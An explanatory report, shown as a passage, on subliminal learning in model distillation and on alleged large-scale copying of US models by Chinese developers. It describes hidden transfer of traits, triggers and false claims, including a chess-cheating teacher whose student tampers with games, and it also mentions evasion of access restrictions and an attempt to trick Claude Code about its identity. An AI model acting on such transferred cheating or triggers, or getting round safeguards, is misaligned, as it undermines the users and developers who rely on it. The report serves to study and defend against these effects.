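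The effect also appeared with code, and with reasoning traces after the researchers filtered out references to the trait. A misaligned teacher could also pass on misalignment. But *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) describes that effect as modest and diffuse, because the student behaves worse in general without acquiring a specific aim.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students with the same starting parameters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out its core. Suppose both models start at $\theta_0$ and training moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the student's training prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about $J\Delta$. One training step towards those outputs moves the student by

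$$\delta = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. It moves towards the teacher unless the teacher's outputs on those prompts haven't changed. If a small training step made the teacher like owls more, the student's step will also tend to make it like owls more.

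A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows why the starting point matters. Its preference for owls is $a$, and the number it outputs is $a + b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $a$ by 1, and so its output by 1. A student with the same starting point matches this output by raising $a$ and $b$ by a half each, so its preference for owls rises half as much as the teacher's did. A different student, whose output is $b - a$, raises its output by 1 by raising $b$ by a half and lowering $a$ by a half, so its preference for owls falls.

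### From one training step to many

The theorem covers only the student's first step. After that, the student's parameters and the matrix $J$ have changed. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole process in a small image-recognition network with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. They trained the teacher to recognise handwritten digits, then trained the student to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

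The student recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. At 78% of steps, training moved the student at least slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. The average overlap was tiny, a cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, so these tiny overlaps, added up over many steps, had caused almost all of the improvement in digit recognition.

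A student that shares a starting point with its teacher doesn't always pick up the teacher's errors. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals while still recognising digits correctly, then had students copy only its digit outputs. Students with a very small plain network picked up the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, and wider networks picked up less. Two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, picked up almost none. For an error to pass to the student, the outputs it copies must reflect the part of the teacher that changed.

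For language models, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, identified much of what the student learns. They compared the teacher's internal activations, $h$, with and without the instruction to love an animal:

$$v = \text{average over prompts } x \text{ of } \big[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

Adding this single vector to the original model's activations made it behave much as if it had received the instruction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student hardly acquired the trait. The student's own activations also shifted in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect. The vectors for some animals, such as raccoons and frogs, didn't change the original model's preferences, and preferences for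 those animals didn't transfer to students either.

This account also explains why transfer usually fails between unrelated models. The vector affects the numbers in ways specific to one model, so a different model trained on those numbers doesn't learn the same trait. A vector taken from OLMo, another open model, made OLMo worse at predicting the lists that Qwen wrote under the matching instruction.

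### Skills, triggers and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits more complex than a favourite animal can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data.

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions | 97.6% | 44.1% | 26.6% after training on an ordinary teacher's answers |
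| Replies in French if the prompt has a female name | 90,000 lists of numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% for male names or no name |
| Tries to cheat at chess | 100,000 lists of numbers | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | At most 10.9% for the original model and control students |

The chess result is the most relevant to dishonesty. After training on nothing but numbers, the student won 43% of its games against a chess program that it could beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. The controls included students of teachers with random vectors added to their activations, so general damage from the training can't explain the cheating.

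Restricting training to the attention layers in both models raised the student's letter-counting accuracy to 59.8%. The best single vector that Dubiński and colleagues found reached only 48.8% on the same task, so Blank and colleagues' account may not explain everything that transfers.

However, the French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which outsiders usually can't get from a closed model. With text alone, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists to transfer the French trigger, and the student responded to at most 17% of female names. A student that saw only text completely failed to learn an entirely new skill, predicting the outputs of a random network. Letter counting also failed to transfer to a different model family. A Nemotron student of the Qwen teacher scored 9.5% and its control scored 9.3%, although training Nemotron directly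 on the task raised its score to 80.9%.

Morgulis and Hewitt tried to pass specific false or harmful claims, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", from teacher to student. They trained a vector that made the teacher produce the claim, then had the teacher write lists of numbers with that vector active. Four models assigned the claims a higher probability after training on lists from a teacher based on the same model. The probabilities remained low, so the students would rarely state the claims unprompted.

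### When hidden transfer happens

Early studies disagreed about whether subliminal learning was more than a quirk of one training method. Most had used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the model's weight matrices $W$ and learns a limited correction to it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the correction $BA$ can be, and $\alpha$ scales it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

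Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that this pattern came from using the same learning rate at every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred traits best. With 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. But with 500,000 different lists, training all the parameters also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a smaller set of lists was much less effective than adding new ones.

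Limiting how much training can change a model is a common way to prevent side effects. Feng and colleagues cite work in which a penalty on such changes kept emergent misalignment within the subject of the training data, but in their own experiments, similar penalties strengthened hidden transfer. They suggest that a tightly limited student can't memorise thousands of lists, so it learns the simple preference that helps to explain all of them.

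Nief and colleagues also found that a student's trained preference can depend largely on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained to prefer wolves named them 50% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only 13% without it. The untrained model named them 9% of the time. Feng and colleagues' correction doesn't address this limit because they tested their students with the prompt used in training. A trait that appears only under one prompt may be less dangerous in ordinary use, but it is also easier for testers to miss.

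The effect can spread beyond text. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on 100,000 lists of numbers also showed the teacher's trait in the images they generated. But it usually takes a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations used tens of thousands of separately generated examples. That is a small amount for a company, but more than s1 or LIMO used to teach reasoning.

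### Students of well-behaved teachers

The theorem applies to good traits as well as bad ones. A teacher that has become more honest through training should also push a student with the same starting point towards honesty, but the experiments on hidden transfer tested preferences, skills and misconduct instead. Students also pick up good behaviour that is visible in the teacher's outputs. The copies of ChatGPT became less toxic because they learned its refusals, and students trained on answers with unfamiliar claims removed made up fewer facts about obscure people.

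In the control groups of Hu and colleagues' study, training on ordinary Alpaca answers made Llama more honest when providing facts, and training on correct medical advice did the same for Qwen. But Alpaca also lowered Llama's statistics score from 70.8 to 29.2, so training on good answers doesn't make a model more honest in every situation.

Abstention is harder to pass on to a student than refusal because when to abstain depends on the student's own knowledge. It is easier to pass on when the teacher and student start from the same model, since they then have mostly the same gaps in their knowledge. If that teacher is trained to abstain when unsure, a student trained on its outputs might learn both to abstain and when to do so.

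### What filtering can remove

A filter can remove false statements that its checker recognises, but even a good filter may leave too many behind. Suppose 5% of a teacher's answers contain harmful errors, and a filter removes 80% of those along with 5% of the good answers. Roughly 1.1% of the remaining answers would still contain harmful errors. Hu and colleagues measured a fall in honesty at about that level, but their bad examples were all of one kind and deliberately wrong, and scattered accidental errors may do less harm.

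Filtering for meaning does much less against hidden traits, because a list of numbers contains no statement to remove. In an experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher model that favored something, such as the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned it and used a model that had been told the preference to remove subtle hints. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, even when they came from a different model family than the teacher. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the answers, which people and models could often spot by reading them. Much of this transfer was therefore ordinary learning from clues the filter missed.

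Selecting data can also introduce a bias without any teacher writing a word. Each example in a preference dataset has a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$ to a prompt $p$. A method called logit-linear selection scores each pair by how much an instruction $s$, such as "You really love owls", would push a model towards the preferred answer:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

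Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer. Students trained only on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the preference, even though every pair came from an ordinary dataset. A developer who uses a biased model to filter data could in principle pass that model's bias to a student in the same way.

Changing the text works better than inspecting it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal. A developer can't shuffle the steps of a mathematical proof, but could have a model from another family rewrite it. Kitkana and Arora's method of removing the overlapping part of each training step also works, but requires knowing which trait to look for. Penalising the student early in training for moving away from its starting point is a milder remedy, and lowered its digit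 accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

The simplest protection against hidden transfer is to choose a teacher from a different model family from the student's. DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students had this protection, but R1 did not, since an earlier version of R1 generated much of its training data. The protection isn't complete, because Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. It also doesn't prevent false answers, bad advice or excessive warmth from spreading, because any student can learn these from the text itself.

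## The large-scale copying of leading models in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, US companies and agencies accused several Chinese developers of collecting answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in bulk, through fake accounts and resellers, and training their own models on them. There is good evidence that copying on this scale took place, but much less about how much it improved the student models, and almost none about whether it made them less truthful.

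### What the companies collected

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies: MiniMax (13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). An exchange is one request and Claude's response to it. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* gave new counts for five companies, totaling about 190 million exchanges.

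| Company | Exchanges | Period (2026) | What the company used Claude for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 151 million | May to July | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 23 million | May to July | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning traces, answers to its own customers |
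| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Cleaning up reasoning traces, grading, writing tasks and tests |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 0.4 million | 20 days in March and April | Redoing its users' coding sessions, grading |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to who copied most. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. Exchanges also don't correspond one-to-one with training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and an agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task.

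The companies mainly wanted skills in reasoning, coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. Several also used Claude as a grader. According to Anthropic's February report, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, which made it a reward model for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently expected the new model to be a better teacher, but the switch doesn't show how much MiniMax's own model learned.

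OpenAI similarly told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. On 8 September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and described distillation as the "core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, not from any measurement of what the student models gained.

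Some of the agencies' details conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. R1 had already come out in January, so these two models could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

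Chinese researchers have described smaller projects openly. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in Chinese and English, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. This appears to be the o1 replication team's model that lost about 6 points on a Chinese factuality test. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, and a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating agents. The researchers had no reason to invent this, so their papers are the most trustworthy evidence that Chinese developers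 train on American models' outputs, though they don't confirm the covert campaigns.

### How China and the companies responded

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and Associated Press (2026) reported that Beijing "hit back" the next day.

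China's commerce ministry had already responded to an earlier accusation that Moonshot copied American models to build Kimi K3. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the response, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. According to CSET's summary, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. A US official told Reuters that, in private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft.

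Distillation is a standard technique, and the Chinese papers show that the blanket denial is wrong. But a company could use some outputs from American models without depending on them, so how much the copying contributed matters more here than whether it happened.

### How much the copied text could teach

One reason for doubt is that outsiders get only text, which carries far less information per query than token probabilities. If a teacher gives one answer a probability of $p_1$ and another $p_2$, a developer who sees only text has to repeat the question and count the answers to find out which is more likely. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the number of repetitions has to be about

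$$n = \frac{4\left[p_1 + p_2 - (p_1-p_2)^2\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.40$ and $p_2 = 0.35$, that is about 1,200 queries, whereas a developer who can see the probabilities needs only one.

This objection is weak for reasoning. The s1 and LIMO projects got large gains from about a thousand reasoning traces each, and DeepSeek trained its own distilled models on 800,000 examples. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times as many. Even if most were fragments of longer tasks or never went into training, Alibaba had enough text to teach a capable base model new reasoning patterns.

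The objection is stronger for facts. At a generous average of 5,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have collected about 755 billion tokens, or about 2% of the 36 trillion used to pretrain Qwen3. Most of a Qwen model's knowledge of the world must therefore come from its own pretraining. Text about coding tasks is also a poor source of names and dates.

Another reason for doubt is that these companies also do their own reinforcement learning, which could account for much of their progress. But some of that work also relied on Claude. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and Alibaba used it to help build reinforcement learning environments and research model designs. If a model improves by practising on tasks that Claude wrote and graded, the gain comes partly from Claude, even though the model never imitated Claude's text. Using Claude to write training software is different,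 since any competent programmer could have given the same help more slowly.

To measure the effect of copying, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without the teacher's outputs, using the same amount of computation, and test both versions on tasks unlike the training data. No one has published such an experiment for any of the accused companies' leading models. The nearest equivalent is DeepSeek's comparison between reinforcement learning and training on R1's traces. Training on the traces produced clearly better results, but the student had only 32 billion parameters and the teacher was DeepSeek's own model.

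Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation produced "significant uplift" in reasoning, coding and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also reports that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied text contains little about either. That would be an important result, because the 2023 copies of ChatGPT improved mainly on the skills their training data targeted. It is plausible, since better reasoning could help a student model use knowledge it already had from pretraining. But Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't describe the student models or the tests, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect was.

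People with a stake in the answer disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, wrote that their advances depend "in significant part" on American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists several other things Chinese developers may get from the United States, including smuggled chips, purchased training environments and returning employees. It calls the influence of distillation "plausibly significant", which is about as strong a claim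 as the public evidence supports.

### Why a three-month gap proves little

Many of the accused companies' models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. People often cite the small gap between these models and the best closed ones as a sign that copying works. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as each open-weight model on an index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind.

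| Model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo (2026) | Amazon | 175 |

Meta was only 71 days behind in July 2024, before the campaigns that the US agencies describe, and it is not among the companies they accuse. A small gap can therefore arise without such campaigns. Developers read the same research, hire people with similar training and aim for the same benchmarks. Raschka points out that closed developers may hold back their strongest models, which would make the true gap larger than the public one.

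Moonshot's lead of about three months over Amazon is more suggestive, because Moonshot has been accused of copying and Amazon hasn't. But the companies differ in many other ways, and we can't tell from comparing two models which difference mattered.

The release dates somewhat limit what copying can explain. The US agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. The data probably came too late to play much part in pretraining, though there was time for some fine-tuning. The only attempt to copy Fable that Anthropic describes in its account of the campaigns was by Zhipu, which gave up and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

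Other measures put the gap at four to five months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a person. The length closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months, so the lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} = 1.74$ times as long as the best open model can.

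The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on Artificial Analysis' headline index and projected that open-weight models would catch up on 3 December 2026. But the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost constant at just under five months. The gap on Raschka's somewhat different index was still three months on the predicted date. Dborin noted that much of the models' overall improvement had been in coding. We would expect this whether developers had copied coding skills in particular or had put most of their own effort into coding because customers pay for it.

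Wherever their skills came from, the new models have abilities that go beyond benchmark performance and their teachers' style. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 "genuinely capable" of many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth. By contrast, they thought no one had used R1 for economically valuable work.

### Facts, safety and altered answers

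If these models got much of their skill from copying, they might do worse on factual recall than their other scores suggest. MiniMax M2, which the US agencies say MiniMax improved with outputs from Claude and Gemini, has strong capability scores and weak recall. But so do OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Microsoft's phi-4. A small model, or one trained on a lot of synthetic text, can show this pattern without anyone having copied a rival.

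A good test of how copying affects a model would compare suspected copies with other models of the same size and similar benchmark scores. It would measure their accuracy on obscure facts, their performance on tasks invented after both were trained, and how often they answer "I don't know." The public evidence includes no such test. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he tied this to better detection of copying, so it is more a prediction about access to the leading models than a finding about the copies.

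There is a similar lack of data on safety. Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards do not transfer. This must be true of protections outside the model, such as the separate classifiers that block requests. It is less obvious for refusals, since the 2023 copies of ChatGPT learned those by imitation. Whether a student model learns to refuse probably depends on which exchanges the developer collected, since one trained mostly on successful coding sessions would see few refusals.

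Defences against copying may make students less truthful. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that US companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers, so that the copied text is less useful. If the changes include errors that the copier's filters miss, the student will learn those errors. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that even a small share of such errors could make a student less honest. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing it.

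Claude also now summarises its reasoning before responding, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. A summary may leave out the false starts and checks that seem to have helped earlier student models. No one has reported how either defence affects models trained on the outputs.

### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

When a model identifies itself as another company's model, some people treat this as proof of copying. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, for example, users found that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Training on a teacher's answers could cause this, because the student learns the name as it learns any other frequent phrase.

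The name "ChatGPT" could also come from the web. Guo and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek pretrained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic text, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. A base model trained on such pages could learn that assistants often call themselves ChatGPT. It would still be learning from another model's outputs, but without a campaign to collect them.

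Anthropic's September report adds a third explanation, that the answer came from Claude itself. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the responses as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same with some requests from people using outside coding tools. A customer who asked "Kimi" for its name and got the answer "Claude" might therefore have received an accurate reply. Testers can't rule this out through a company's website or paid interface, but they can if the model is open-weight, by downloading it and running it locally.

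Little systematic evidence shows how often each explanation applies. Even a confirmed case would not show that the student had gained the teacher's abilities, since it could learn the teacher's name from a few examples without learning to reason like it. Nor does the absence of a wrong name show that a model was trained independently, because a developer can find and replace a teacher's name with a simple text search. The US agencies also report that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. If that worked, and MiniMax trained a student on the output, the student would have learned to identify itself correctly as a MiniMax model from Claude's outputs.
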